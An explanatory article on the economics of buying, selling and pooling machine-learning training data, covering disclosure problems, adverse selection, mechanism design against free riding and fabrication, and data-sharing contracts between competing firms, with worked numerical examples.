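# Markets and Incentives for Sharing Training Data Between Firms, and the Problem of Pricing Its Quality

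## What makes training data hard to buy and sell

Training data is the set of examples developers use to build a machine-learning model, such as text for a language model, road footage for a driving system, or labelled messages for a spam filter. Firms that train models collect much of this data themselves, and many could do better by buying more or by pooling their data with other firms. *A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) defines a data market as any mechanism through which buyers and sellers exchange datasets, or derived products such as query results and trained models, directly or through an intermediary.

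Markets for training data are young. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) found that most sales are still private deals negotiated case by case between two firms. Grain traders also used to quarrel over quality, until official grades and futures contracts gave them a shared standard. Data is harder to grade than grain. A supplier usually knows more than a buyer about how the data was produced, and a buyer who inspects it closely enough to find out may no longer need to buy it.

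### What firms trade, and in what arrangements

Published text is the most familiar kind of training data. News Corp licenses its journalism to OpenAI, and Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google. Labels are judgments that people attach to existing records. OpenAI, for example, hired the outsourcing firm Sama to label text for a classifier that detects harmful content in ChatGPT. *Selling Training Data* (Huang, Zhao and Zhong, 2024) gives this example and one about sensor records, in which the self-driving company Wayve supplements data from its own vehicles with driving data from carmakers and fleet partners. Expert work is data made to order. Mercor connects AI labs with specialists and arranges for them to write it.

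Internal business records are the newest kind of training data to be traded. Brokers now ask companies to sell their documents, emails, support tickets and Slack workplace messages, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). These records appeal to buyers because together they can show how people did a piece of work, which the public web rarely does. In an example from 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trade, a ticket contains a report that an employee cannot log in to a website, Slack holds the engineers' discussion of the cause, an email gives the solution, and the code repository shows the change.

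Researchers have modelled several ways of exchanging data. In a pool without payments, firms give their data to an operator, and each receives something drawn from the others' data in return. Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation*, study a pool whose members all want to estimate the same average. Each record costs a fixed sum to collect, and each member decides how much to collect, what to submit, and how to combine its own records with what it receives.

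A broker brings money into the arrangement. In the model in *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025), the broker publishes its rules and asks each contributor for a certain number of records. The contributors choose what to submit, and the broker sells random selections from the combined data to buyers and divides the revenue among the contributors. SimpleClosure, a firm that helps failed startups wind down, acts as a broker when it arranges the sale of their code and chat archives to AI labs, as reported in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026).

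In a direct sale, the buyer deals with suppliers itself. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) describes one buyer facing several sellers. The buyer must decide whom to buy from, how much to buy and what to pay, but only the sellers know their own cost per record and how good their records are.

### Why data is an unusual good

Economists call a good rival if, as with bread, one person's use of it leaves less for others. Data is not rival, since any number of firms can train on the same dataset at once. Once someone has collected the data, each additional user adds value at almost no cost, so giving it away would create the most value, but it would pay nobody for collecting it. Contracts can also make data rival. *Pricing the Unpriced Asset* (2026) points out that an exclusive licence shuts everyone else out, and that in some cases each extra non-exclusive licence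 reduces the value of those already sold. A firm whose data gives it an edge over a competitor loses that edge if the competitor gets the same data.

Another difficulty is that training data is easy to copy. Collecting it may cost a great deal, but a second copy costs almost nothing, so competition tends to push the price towards the cost of a copy. Zhang and colleagues note that sellers cannot recover what they spent at that price. Any customer can also resell the data and compete with the original seller.

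The worth of a dataset also depends on the buyer. A dataset's quality is how much each record improves the buyer's estimate or model. In the simplest setting, a single number captures it. Hu and colleagues write V for the noise per record, so a higher V means a less informative record. The buyer's squared error after buying n records is roughly V/n. If the task is to estimate the average of a bell-shaped distribution, V is the variance. A hundred records with V = 4 are therefore about as useful as twenty-five with V = 1.

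Suppose two firms each consider buying the same hundred records, with V = 1. One already holds a hundred comparable records, and the purchase cuts its error from 0.01 to 0.005. The other holds nine hundred, and its error falls from about 0.0011 to 0.0010. The purchase reduces the first firm's error by about 45 times as much as the second's.

Two firms whose models perform equally well can value the same dataset differently. Huang and colleagues imagine two companies, A and B, each with a classifier that checks an AI system's responses before release. Tested on 100 safe and 100 harmful responses, A's classifier wrongly flags 20 safe ones and lets 40 harmful ones through, while B's wrongly flags 16 and lets 44 through. Both are right 70% of the time. A seller offers a dataset that would correct 55% of the false alarms and all the missed harms. If each company combines it with its own data in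 the way the seller recommends, A's accuracy rises to 95.5% and B's to 96.4%. At a price equal to 26 percentage points of accuracy, only B buys. A single quality score for the dataset would miss this difference, because the dataset's value to each company depends on which mistakes it corrects.

Buyers of business records see something similar. Nick Heiner of the data company Surge AI said that varied, detailed Slack conversations from one firm may be worth more than all of another's messages, emails and calendars, according to Newsroom America's summary of the MIT Technology Review report. No company has published a test comparing models trained on such archives with models trained on the alternatives, so these buyers are also partly guessing.

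### Arrow's disclosure paradox

A buyer who is unsure what a dataset would do for its model can ask to inspect it, but the seller has reason to refuse. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote of information that "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information". By then the purchaser has acquired it without paying. If the seller refuses to show the dataset, the buyer has to decide without knowing what it is worth.

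Arrow added that showing information to a buyer would do no harm if the seller could keep enforceable rights over its *use*. He doubted that law could do this completely, because using information in production reveals some of it, and because it is hard to define one item of information precisely enough to tell it from similar ones. A dataset is easier to define than an idea, and a licence can forbid a prospective customer to train on files it has only inspected. But inspecting a dataset gives away more than hearing a trade secret does, because a firm that opens a data file has a perfect copy of it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas make this point under the name "verification paradox". They add that inspection cannot settle legal questions, such as whether the people in the records consented or who owns the copyright.

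Sellers have found partial solutions to the problem. *A Survey of Data Marketplaces and Their Business Models* (2022) lists free samples, ratings by earlier customers, and "sandboxes", controlled environments where a buyer can work with the real data but not download it. However, the seller chooses the sample, and the ratings come from customers with different tasks and different data of their own. A sandbox comes closest to a real trial, though only if the buyer can run a meaningful training experiment in it.

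*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) describes a more recent idea, a marketplace where AI agents examine information for a buyer and reliably forget whatever they do not purchase. This suits a passage of text that either answers a question or does not, but it suits a training set less well, because neither a person nor a machine can tell from the records alone how much they will improve a model.

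Arrow suggested that a buyer who cannot inspect information may judge it by the average past value of information of that class. Buying on this basis has a bad effect on who is willing to sell.

### Adverse selection

Suppose a type of dataset comes in two grades. Half of the datasets are worth 100 to a buyer and half are worth 20. Only sellers know which grade they have, so a buyer will pay no more than the average, 60. Owners of the good datasets want at least 70, perhaps because collecting them was expensive, so they withdraw. Buyers work out that only the poor datasets remain, and the price falls to 20. No good datasets are sold, even though selling them at a price between 70 and 100 would have benefited both sides.

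The result depends on q, the share of datasets that are good. The average dataset is worth 20 + 80q, which reaches 70 when q is 62.5%. Above that share, sellers of good data stay and the market works, though they subsidise sellers of bad data. Below it, sellers of good data leave, so a modest inflow of poor data can destroy a working market.

Economists call this adverse selection, and the classic account, Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), is about used cars. In a harsher version with many grades, quality runs evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times as much, so every car should be sold. But at any price p up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell, so the average car on offer has quality p/2 and is worth three quarters of p to a buyer. No buyer will pay p for that, so no car is sold at any price. Akerlof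 concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest trade that disappears, as well as the money that cheated customers lose.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) compares data to used cars because buyers cannot observe its quality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a dataset an awkward kind of "experience good", a product whose quality buyers learn only by using it, because nobody can verify its accuracy from the file alone. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of six data brokers that worked with Facebook's advertising system, which found that more than 40% of the personal attributes the brokers sold were inaccurate. The study covered advertising data, not training data, but it shows that poor data can sell for a long time.

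The used-car analogy is weaker for data partly because a dataset's seller keeps a copy, and so might accept a low price for an archive that already exists. The argument therefore applies most strongly to data that someone must still pay to collect, or whose release would compromise privacy, require legal work or weaken the owner's advantage over competitors. It also requires the seller to know more than the buyer. Akerlof showed that when both sides are equally unsure about each car, trade goes ahead at a price that reflects expected quality. A bankrupt startup has little idea how much its old chat logs would improve a language model, but it does know whether they are genuine. A labelling contractor likewise knows whether people did the labelling.

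Akerlof's remedies were guarantees, brand names and licensing. The counterparts for data are warranties about where the records came from, certificates under standards such as ISO 8000, and datasheets, which describe how a dataset was made. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that these work only if the assurance costs a bad seller more than a good one. Any seller can write a flattering datasheet, so a datasheet is informative only if an audit makes false claims expensive.

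### Misreporting, and rules that reward honesty

Data suppliers can create faults as well as conceal them, whereas used-car dealers mostly conceal faults that already exist. A dataset is contaminated when sound records are mixed with ones that are wrong, copied, planted, or machine-written where the seller promised human work. Akerlof described a similar problem with rice in India, where someone had added stones of the same colour and shape as the grains and housewives had to pick them out.

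Misreporting means stating a false quality or cost, or submitting altered data. Fabrication is misreporting in which a supplier submits invented data as if it had collected it. Chen and colleagues point out in their study of pools that a firm can collect a few genuine records, fit a statistical model to them, and draw as many imitations from the model as it likes. The imitations will pass a simple check, so careful fabrication is hard to detect. Firms in a pool may also free ride, using others' data while contributing little of their own.

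Economists approach such problems by designing mechanisms, which are published rules that set what each participant receives and pays based on what they all submit. Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 economics prize for this work, introduced the idea around 1960, according to the Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007).

Suppose that a concert ticket is sold by sealed-bid auction, that it is worth $100 to one bidder, and that the best rival bid is $70. If the winner pays its own bid, an honest bid of $100 gains nothing. Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize* gives the ideal bid as $70.01, for a gain of $29.99, but finding it requires a guess about the rivals. In 1961 William Vickrey proposed that the highest bidder should win and pay the second-highest bid. The honest bidder then pays $70 and gains $30. A bid of $60 would lose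 the ticket and the gain. A bid of $500 would change nothing here, but against a rival bid of $150 it would win a $100 ticket for $150. Because a bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays, it gains nothing by bidding below the ticket's value. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* has a short proof of this for any number of bidders and any bids.

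A mechanism is incentive compatible if honesty is each participant's best choice. Vickrey's auction is incentive compatible in the strict, dominant-strategy sense, because honesty is best whatever the others do. In the weaker Nash sense, honesty only has to be best if the others are honest. For example, two witnesses might be questioned separately and each rewarded if their accounts agree. Each does best to tell the truth if the other does, but a witness who knows the other will tell a particular lie does better to tell the same lie.

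The auction is also individually rational, meaning that no participant does worse by joining than by staying out, because an honest bidder never pays more than the ticket is worth to it. A data pool meets this condition if each firm does at least as well as it would by collecting and using only its own data. Budget balance means that payments to contributors equal the money taken from buyers. This condition matters because someone has to fund the bonuses for honesty. Chen and colleagues, in their broker model, criticise earlier schemes for assuming a large budget without saying who supplies it.

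Vickrey's rule does not carry over directly to data. A bidder for a ticket privately knows one thing, the ticket's value to it, and its bid doesn't change the ticket. A data seller privately knows at least two things, its cost and the quality of its data, and the buyer uses the claimed quality to decide how many records to order. A seller can adjust one claim against the other to get a larger order while its overall bid looks the same, and it can also tamper with the data.

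Even in simpler trades, some deals that would benefit both sides inevitably fail. In the Nobel committee's example, Erika might sell a piano to Peter, and each privately knows what it is worth to them, somewhere between 0 and 1. They name prices simultaneously and, if his is higher than hers, trade at the midpoint. She gains by naming a little more than her true value and he by naming a little less, so at best they trade only when the piano is worth at least 0.25 more to him than to her. A piano worth 0.5 to her and 0.7 to him goes unsold. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism with voluntary participation can capture every gain in such a trade. In a data sale, both sides' values are hidden too, and so is the data's quality.

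## Free riding in data pools

Even if every firm is honest, a pool that gives everything to every member ends up with too little data, because each firm pays for the samples it collects while all members share the benefit. Chen and colleagues show this for the pool described above, whose members all want to estimate the same average.

The firms sample from a normal distribution. They know its variance σ² and the cost c of one sample, but not its mean. A firm with n samples has an expected squared error of σ²/n, the V/n of the previous section. Its loss is that error plus its spending on samples, so a firm working alone loses σ²/n + cn. Adding error and spending assumes that firms put a fixed money value on accuracy. The loss is lowest, at 2σ√c, when the firm collects n = σ/√c samples. Beyond that point, one more sample cuts the error by less than c.

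Suppose σ = 10, c = 0.01, and there are 16 firms. A firm working alone collects 100 samples. Its error is 1 and it spends 1, for a total loss of 2.

### Why the naive pool collects too little

If all m firms can use every sample, their combined loss from N samples is mσ²/N + cN, which is lowest at N = σ√(m/c). In the example that is 400 samples, or 25 from each firm. Each firm then has an error of 0.25 and spends 0.25, for a total loss of 0.5, a quarter of its loss when working alone.

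The firms will not stick to this plan by themselves. If the other fifteen collect 25 samples each, a firm that collects nothing still receives 375. Its error is 0.27 and it has no collection costs, so its loss is 0.27 instead of 0.5. Collecting its own 25 samples would have cost 0.25 and reduced its error by less than 0.02. Those samples would also have reduced each of the other firms' errors by a similar amount, but a firm minimizing its own loss ignores that. Chen and colleagues find that a firm gains by free riding on the joint plan whenever the pool has at least three members.

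Contributions therefore shrink until some firm finds another sample worth its cost. A firm's error depends on the size of the pool and not on who filled it, so the firm compares the cost of a sample, c, with the marginal reduction in error, σ²/N², and stops collecting once N reaches σ/√c. In a Nash equilibrium, where no firm gains by changing only its own choice, the sixteen firms thus collect 100 samples in total, as many as one firm would collect alone. If they split the work equally, each collects about six samples and has a loss of 1.06. If one firm collects all 100, its loss is 2 and the others' is 1, which gives the same average.

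The naive pool is still better than no pool, because the firms split the cost of those 100 samples. But their estimates are no more accurate than before, and the waste grows as more firms join. The total loss is σ√c(m + 1), compared with 2σ√(mc) at the joint optimum. That is 1.25 times the optimum for four firms, 2.1 times for sixteen and five times for a hundred.

Firms also free ride when they train a model together. In federated learning, a server coordinates the training while each firm's records stay on its own machines. Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues (2024), in *FACT or Fiction*, find that for each sample the other firms use, a firm wants to use exactly one fewer of its own. If collection costs differ, only the firm with the lowest cost collects any data. For example, a firm that pays 0.0081 per sample wants 111 samples, while firms that pay 0.01 want only 100. The first firm's 111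 samples are more than the others want, so they collect none.

Free riding can undermine laws that force firms to share data. In *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) imagine a government that requires makers of self-driving cars to pool their road data. The makers respond by driving fewer test miles, and each ends up training on about as much data as it did before the law.

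### Tying what a firm receives to what it gives

The simplest fix is to give a firm the others' data only if it submits a minimum number of samples, which is 25 in the example. A firm that submits 24 gets nothing back, so its best option is to collect 100 samples for itself and lose 2, while a firm that submits 25 loses 0.5. A firm has no reason to submit more than 25, since another sample would cost 0.01 and save it less than 0.001. Chen and colleagues show that the joint optimum is an equilibrium under this rule and that every firm does better than it would alone. The rule works only if firms cannot alter or invent data.

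Karimireddy and colleagues use a gradual version, which they call accuracy shaping. The server adjusts the accuracy of the model it returns to each firm according to how much that firm contributed. It can lower accuracy by training on part of the data or by adding noise. In the example, a firm that contributes up to 100 samples, the number it would collect anyway, gets an estimate no better than its own data would give. For each sample beyond 100, the server lowers the error of the estimate it returns by slightly more than the sample's cost of 0.01, so the firm gains by contributing more until it receives the best estimate the whole pool can support.

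As a result, each firm collects about 197 samples, and the pool holds about 3,149. The 97 extra samples cost a firm 0.97, and its error falls by the same amount, from 1 to 0.03.

In equilibrium, every firm contributes enough to earn the full model, so the server never has to carry out its published threat to hand out degraded ones. If a firm stopped at 150 samples, it would receive an estimate with an error of about 0.5 and lose slightly more than if it had gone on to 197. The threat depends on the server's commitment, because once the data are in, withholding accuracy from a firm benefits nobody. If the server became known for relenting, it would soon be running a naive pool.

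Accuracy shaping maximises the amount of data but barely benefits the firms. Each loses 2, as it would alone, apart from a margin the designer can make as small as they like. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this holds generally, and say that the gains from pooling go to the people who use the better model. Accuracy shaping may therefore suit a regulator who wants safer cars, but sixteen firms designing a pool for themselves would have little reason to choose it over the threshold rule, under which each would spend an eighth as much on collection.

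Their rule has a clearer advantage when a problem is too expensive for any one firm. Suppose a model's accuracy after N samples is 1 − 2√(10/N), or zero if that is negative, perfect accuracy is worth 1 to a firm, and a sample costs 0.1. The first 40 samples yield no accuracy and cost 4, so no firm starts alone. A naive pool does not start either. Under accuracy shaping, 32 firms can contribute five samples each, enough for an accuracy of 0.5 at a cost of 0.5 per firm. The firms only break even, but they get a model that none of them would have built alone. Collecting nothing is also an equilibrium, because an empty pool provides no accuracy. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the platform could prevent this by committing to contribute some of its own data.

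The server must also know each firm's costs, because they determine where the rewards begin. A firm whose true cost is 0.01 could report 0.04. The server would then expect it to collect only 50 samples alone and would reward each additional sample more generously. The firm would earn the full model with about 99 samples and cut its loss from 2 to about 1. Bornstein and colleagues argue that accuracy shaping loses its guarantee against free riding once firms can lie about their costs. Karimireddy and colleagues offer a version for unknown costs, in which the server gives up some of the data it could have collected to get honest reports.

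Bornstein and colleagues propose a penalty instead. Each firm agrees to a charge that rises steeply if it uses less data than it would alone, and firms then compete for rewards funded by one another's fees. They design the competition so that each firm does best by reporting its true cost, as long as firms know nothing about each other's costs. The table compares the arrangements in the sixteen-firm example.

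| Arrangement | Samples per firm | Samples in the pool | Error | Loss per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 100 | no pool | 1 | 2 |
| Naive pool | 6.25 | 100 | 1 | 1.06 |
| Threshold rule | 25 | 400 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Penalty | 100 | 1,600 | 0.06 | 1.06, before fees and rewards |
| Accuracy shaping | 197 | 3,149 | 0.03 | 2 |

The penalty and the naive pool cost the firms the same amount, but firms spend too little on data in the naive pool and too much under the penalty.

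### Rewarding varied data

All of these calculations treat every sample as equally good, but firms usually care most about their own customers or patients. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, trained classifiers on fixed-size training sets drawn from two sources. Error on the first source's data fell steadily as that source's share of the training set rose.

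Free riding can increase the total number of samples much more in this setting. In an example adapted from Procaccia and colleagues, Alice and Bob each need a model that handles two kinds of case. Alice's data are 98% the first kind and 2% the second, and Bob's are the reverse. If each contributes one sample, the pair covers both kinds with 96% probability. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice needs about 150 samples to be 95% sure of seeing both. That is also an equilibrium, since Bob already has the coverage he needs and Alice would fall below 95% if she contributed less. Procaccia and colleagues also prove that in other cases even the best equilibrium can require many times more samples than cooperation, with no upper limit on the ratio, and that sometimes there is no equilibrium in which each firm contributes a definite amount.

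Huang, Karimireddy and Jordan (2023), in *Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning*, design a reward for contributing varied data. Their example is a group of national cancer registries, each responsible for its own population. They assume that a patient's outcome depends linearly on the patient's characteristics, and they score a dataset by the logarithm of the determinant of its information matrix, a table of how much the data reveal about each characteristic and combination of characteristics. For two unrelated patient groups, the score is the logarithm of the product of the two sample counts. Fifty patients from each group score log 2,500, ninety from one and ten from the other score log 900, and a hundred from one group are useless for learning about the other.

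Statisticians call this measure the D-criterion. With it, if all registries have the same cost per sample and share everything, their selfish choices produce the mix of samples that is best for the pool as a whole. Huang and colleagues show that this result does not hold in some cases for the other standard measures, such as average or worst-case error.

A pool can have a good mix of data and still have free riders. Suppose three registries each study one effect, and a fourth wants to know the sum of the second and third effects. If each sample costs the fourth at least twice what it costs the others, the fourth collects nothing and calculates its answer from their data. A registry also contributes nothing if another can sample the same patients more cheaply.

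Their remedy sets each firm a target for every type of sample it can collect. A firm that falls short receives a fraction of the pooled data equal to exp(−c × shortfall / r), where c is the cost of collecting one sample and r is the number of independent effects the firm cares about. A surplus of one type does not offset a shortage of another. Suppose c is 0.01, r is 1 and a firm is 50 samples short. It saves 0.5 in collection costs but receives 61% of the data, which lowers its information score by the same amount. It also loses the information from the samples it didn't collect, so it ends up worse off.

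Huang and colleagues prove that meeting the targets is the only equilibrium. This equilibrium yields the most information that any rule could obtain without leaving some firm worse off than it would be alone. As in accuracy shaping, no firm is penalised in equilibrium. However, the designer must know in advance which types of sample each firm can collect, and the proof covers only linear models. Firms must also be unable to see the intermediate models that a server shares during training, since one could be better than the final model a firm has earned.

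Payments can also handle differences between firms. Procaccia and colleagues have a planner calculate a cheap division of the work and pay each firm what its samples cost, which removes any reason to misdescribe its data, but somebody then has to fund the entire collection. Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, adapt a rule whose payments sum to zero. It reimburses each firm's collection costs and charges the firm for the pooled data at a price per sample equal to what one more would be worth to it. With sixteen identical firms the two amounts cancel, so money changes hands only when firms differ. Every equilibrium under this rule is a joint optimum, provided that no firm's data harm another's model and each firm's data help at least three members.

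### Exchange contracts between pairs

Hospitals and universities often cannot sell data. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 2026) proposes a contract for them that needs neither payments nor a server that degrades models. Every pair of members swaps data one for one, up to the size of the smaller collection. If one hospital has 30 records and another has 50, each gives the other 30.

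In the sixteen-firm example, suppose every firm collects 20 samples. A firm that collected one fewer would lose that sample and one from each of the fifteen others, which discourages cutting back. At the joint optimum of 25 each, the sixteen samples a firm would lose are together worth 0.01 to it, exactly what it would save by collecting one fewer. The contract therefore leads each firm to value a sample as the whole group would.

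However, the contract gives no firm a reason to collect more unless the others do too. If the others stay at 20 samples, a firm that collects a 21st gets nothing extra from them. Any equal contribution from 6.25 to 25 samples per firm is therefore an equilibrium, so the pool may hold anywhere from 100 samples, as in the naive pool, to 400.

Hakim and colleagues show that one equilibrium is always best for every firm, and they give a fast method for finding it. The method finds the firm that would stop collecting earliest even if everyone else kept going, fixes the amount that firm collects, and repeats the process with the remaining firms. This equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning no other set of collection levels would make one firm better off without making another worse off. When the firms are identical, it is the joint optimum.

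A coordinator can ask firms for their costs and needs and then recommend this equilibrium. Honest reports are an equilibrium if the coordinator can enforce the recommended amounts, or can exclude firms that fall short and give no credit for extra samples. If the coordinator can only recommend amounts, a firm can gain by lying. Suppose samples cost 1 each, one firm needs 10 for a project worth 100, and another needs 8 for a project worth 20. If both report honestly, the coordinator tells them to collect 6 and 4, and the first firm gains 94. If the first firm claims to have no use for data, the coordinator tells the second to collect 8. The first firm then collects 5, swaps them for 5 of the second firm's, and gains 95.

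Some pairs of firms may refuse to trade, for instance because they compete for the same customers. Hakim and colleagues extend their method to networks where these links are missing. The outcome is still Pareto optimal, but there may no longer be one equilibrium that every firm prefers.

Swapping equal numbers of records is fair only if the records are equally useful. Akrami and Chaudhury (2026), in *The Complexity of Fair and Stable Data Exchange*, instead study exchange by value, where the benefit a firm receives must equal the credit it earns for benefiting others. Since sharing nothing would meet this condition, they also require that no group of firms could all do better by leaving and trading among themselves. When datasets overlap, so that each adds less once a firm has the others, they give an efficient algorithm that meets the value condition as closely as desired. When datasets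 are worth more together, as tissue images and genetic markers can be, they prove that finding such an exchange is as hard as problems with no known efficient method. Their model assumes the data has already been collected, so it does not address the shortage that free riding causes.

### When the data are invented

Every rule in this section counts records, in total or by type, without checking that they are real. The threshold rule therefore doesn't prevent free riding by a firm that makes up data. The firm can submit 25 invented numbers at no cost, receive 375 genuine samples, and leave out its own numbers when it calculates the average. Its loss is 0.27, the same as a free rider's in the naive pool.

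The other firms are worse off than if the cheat had stayed out, because they don't know which records to discard. If the invented numbers have the usual spread but a mean 10 away from the true one, they shift the average of the 400 records by 0.625. Each honest firm's error rises from 0.25 to about 0.64, and its loss from 0.5 to 0.89. If all sixteen firms cheat, the pool contains no information, and each firm goes back to collecting 100 samples of its own.

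Returning a finished model instead of the data makes cheating less attractive, because a firm can't remove its own fabricated data from the model, but cheating can still be profitable. Under accuracy shaping, a firm could collect ten genuine samples, generate the rest of its 197 from a normal distribution centred on their average, and lose about 0.17 instead of 2. Pairwise exchange is easier to cheat, because the firm receives its partners' records and can swap the same 25 fabricated ones with all fifteen partners.

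Rewards for variety may be the most vulnerable to fake records. They pay most for the types of record the pool lacks, so the pool has the fewest genuine examples to check those submissions against.

Karimireddy and colleagues and Hakim and colleagues both acknowledge this gap. Bornstein and colleagues penalize firms for reporting false costs, but explicitly leave firms that send corrupted model updates out of their analysis. Counting records more carefully would not close the gap, because a pool has to examine what the records contain. Where nobody knows the true mean, the pool can compare a firm's records only with the other firms' data.

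## Sharing data with competitors

Firms in the pools described above hold back data because collecting it costs money, but they lose nothing when another member's model improves. Competitors have a second reason to hold back. If two taxi companies pool their trip records, both get better at placing their drivers, so each faces a better-run rival. This reason applies even to data that already exists and is free to share.

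### From data to costs to profits

In *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023) use the taxi example to work out when a company gains more from improving its own model than it loses from improving its rival's. In their setup, a company that trains on n records pays a + b/n^β per kilometre, where a is the cost with a perfect model and b/n^β is the waste from an imperfect one. The exponent β is lower for harder tasks. Halving the waste takes twice the data if β is 1 and four times the data if β is ½.

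Customers then decide how much to buy. Company 1 can charge a price of 1 − q₁ − γq₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the kilometres each company sells. The number γ measures how similar the two services are, from 0 for unrelated products to nearly 1 for almost identical ones. It is negative for products that people use together.

Finally, the companies compete by choosing either how much to produce (Cournot competition) or what price to charge (Bertrand competition), depending on the market. Under Cournot competition, company 1 sells (2 − γ − 2c₁ + γc₂)/(4 − γ²) kilometres, where c₁ and c₂ are the two companies' costs, and its profit is the square of that number. It therefore gains from sharing if twice its own cost saving exceeds γ times its rival's saving. Under Bertrand competition, which is fiercer, its own saving is multiplied by 2 − γ² instead of 2.

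If γ is zero or negative, sharing is always profitable. If it is positive, the company with less data still gains, but the one with more may lose, because pooling cuts its rival's costs much more than its own. Suppose a is 0.5, b is 10, β is 1 and γ is 0.8, and one company has 200 records and the other 100. Separately, their costs are 0.55 and 0.60, and they earn 0.0298 and 0.0171. If they pool everything, both costs fall to 0.533 and both companies earn 0.0278. The smaller company's profit rises by 62% and their combined profit by 18%, but the larger company's profit falls by 7%, so it refuses.

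The table, calculated from Tsoy and Konstantinov's conditions, gives the largest ratio between the two datasets at which the bigger company still agrees to pool all the data.

| Similarity of products (γ) | Quantity competition, easier task (β = 1) | Price competition, easier task | Quantity competition, harder task (β = ½) | Price competition, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.16 | 3.13 | 3.89 | 3.84 |
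| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.87 | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| 0.8 | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.71 | 1.36 |

Firms with equal amounts of data agree to share it in every case in the table. The larger firm is more reluctant when the firms' products are similar or when they compete on price. It is more willing when the task is harder, because additional data is still worth a lot to a firm that already has plenty.

The larger company can also offer part of its data. Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that the two companies agree on the division that maximises the product of their gains, a standard model of bargaining. The smaller company then shares all its data. In the example, the larger one shares about 32 of its 200 records, and profits rise by about 5% for the larger company and 17% for the smaller. If the larger company had 1,000 records instead, it would share about one.

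With three or four companies, the calculation also has to account for which companies form groups to share data. Tsoy and Konstantinov simulated a process in which the company with the most data proposes a group first, and found that groups were smaller when products were more alike or the task was easier. They assume throughout that all records come from the same distribution and that training costs nothing.

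In the 1980s the economists Xavier Vives and Esther Gal-Or studied a similar question about market information, whether competitors should tell each other what they know about uncertain demand. For competing products, they found that firms that choose quantities should keep this information to themselves, while Vives found that firms that choose prices should share it. When a firm learns that demand will be high, it produces more if it chooses quantities, which hurts its rival, and raises its price if it chooses prices, which helps its rival. Gal-Or later showed that the answers reverse when the private information concerns each firm's own costs. Price competition favours sharing demand information in Vives's model but discourages sharing training data, because demand information only helps a firm respond to market conditions, whereas training data makes it a stronger competitor.

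### Contracts that give every firm the same gain

A firm that contributes most of the data may object if its rival gains 17% and it gains only 5%. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) proposes a contract under which every firm's profit rises by the same percentage. The paper assumes that firms compete on the quality of their models and not on price, as hotel search sites do. Customers are more likely to choose a site with a better model, and they book if its recommendation suits them. A firm's profit is its market share times its precision, P(n), the chance that a visitor accepts a recommendation from a model trained on n records. Each firm's market share is proportional to its precision raised to the power r, where r measures how sensitive customers are to quality.

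If every firm's precision rises by the same percentage, no firm takes customers from another. Under the contract, the firm with the most data receives every record in the market, and each other firm receives just enough records to raise its precision by the same percentage.

Suppose P(n) is n/(n + 100), r is 1, and two sites have 300 and 100 records. Their precisions are 0.75 and 0.5, so they split the market 60 to 40 and earn 0.45 and 0.2 per customer. With all 400 records, the larger site's precision rises by 6.7%, to 0.8. To keep the same market split, the smaller site's precision must also rise by 6.7%, to 0.533, which takes 114 records. The larger site therefore receives 100 records and gives 14, and the two earn 0.48 and 0.213. If they pooled everything, each would earn 0.4, which is less than the larger site earns without sharing.

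Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that a contract is Pareto optimal exactly when at least one firm receives all the data, so their contract is Pareto optimal. It also does not depend on r, so the firms can agree on it even if they disagree about how customers respond to quality. Its drawback is that the smaller firm can't catch up. Under it, the two sites together earn 0.693, compared with 0.8 under full sharing.

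The contract is also strategyproof, but only in a narrow sense. A firm that declares fewer records than it has still keeps them all, and holding some back weakens its rivals. Colin-Mourre and colleagues show that a firm never gains by doing this, whatever the others declare, if each additional record improves precision by less than the one before. Their proof covers understating the number of records but not overstating it, because they argue that a firm cannot claim records it doesn't have when it must hand them over. The model leaves out differences in quality because it assumes that every record comes from the same distribution.

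That argument fails if a site can fabricate records. Suppose the smaller site adds 100 invented records to its 100 genuine ones. Under the contract, it then receives about 86 of the larger site's records instead of 14, because all 200 of its records count, and the larger site gets the invented records in return.

Colin-Mourre and colleagues tested the contract on records from the travel site Expedia. They trained models to predict which of 100 groups of hotels a customer would book, and divided 20,000 records among two to ten imaginary firms. Profit gains ranged from 8% for two unequal firms with an easy prediction task to 68% for many firms of similar size with a hard one. Understating gained a single firm at most 0.04%, and at most 1.4% when two firms did it at once, even though the measured precision curve did not fully meet the proof's assumption. The experiment measured only how accuracy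 depends on data. Profits were calculated from an assumed formula for market share, with no firms outside the agreement, so the test did not include customers' choices of site. Firms using the contract would also have to train many models to estimate the precision curve.

### Products that learn from use

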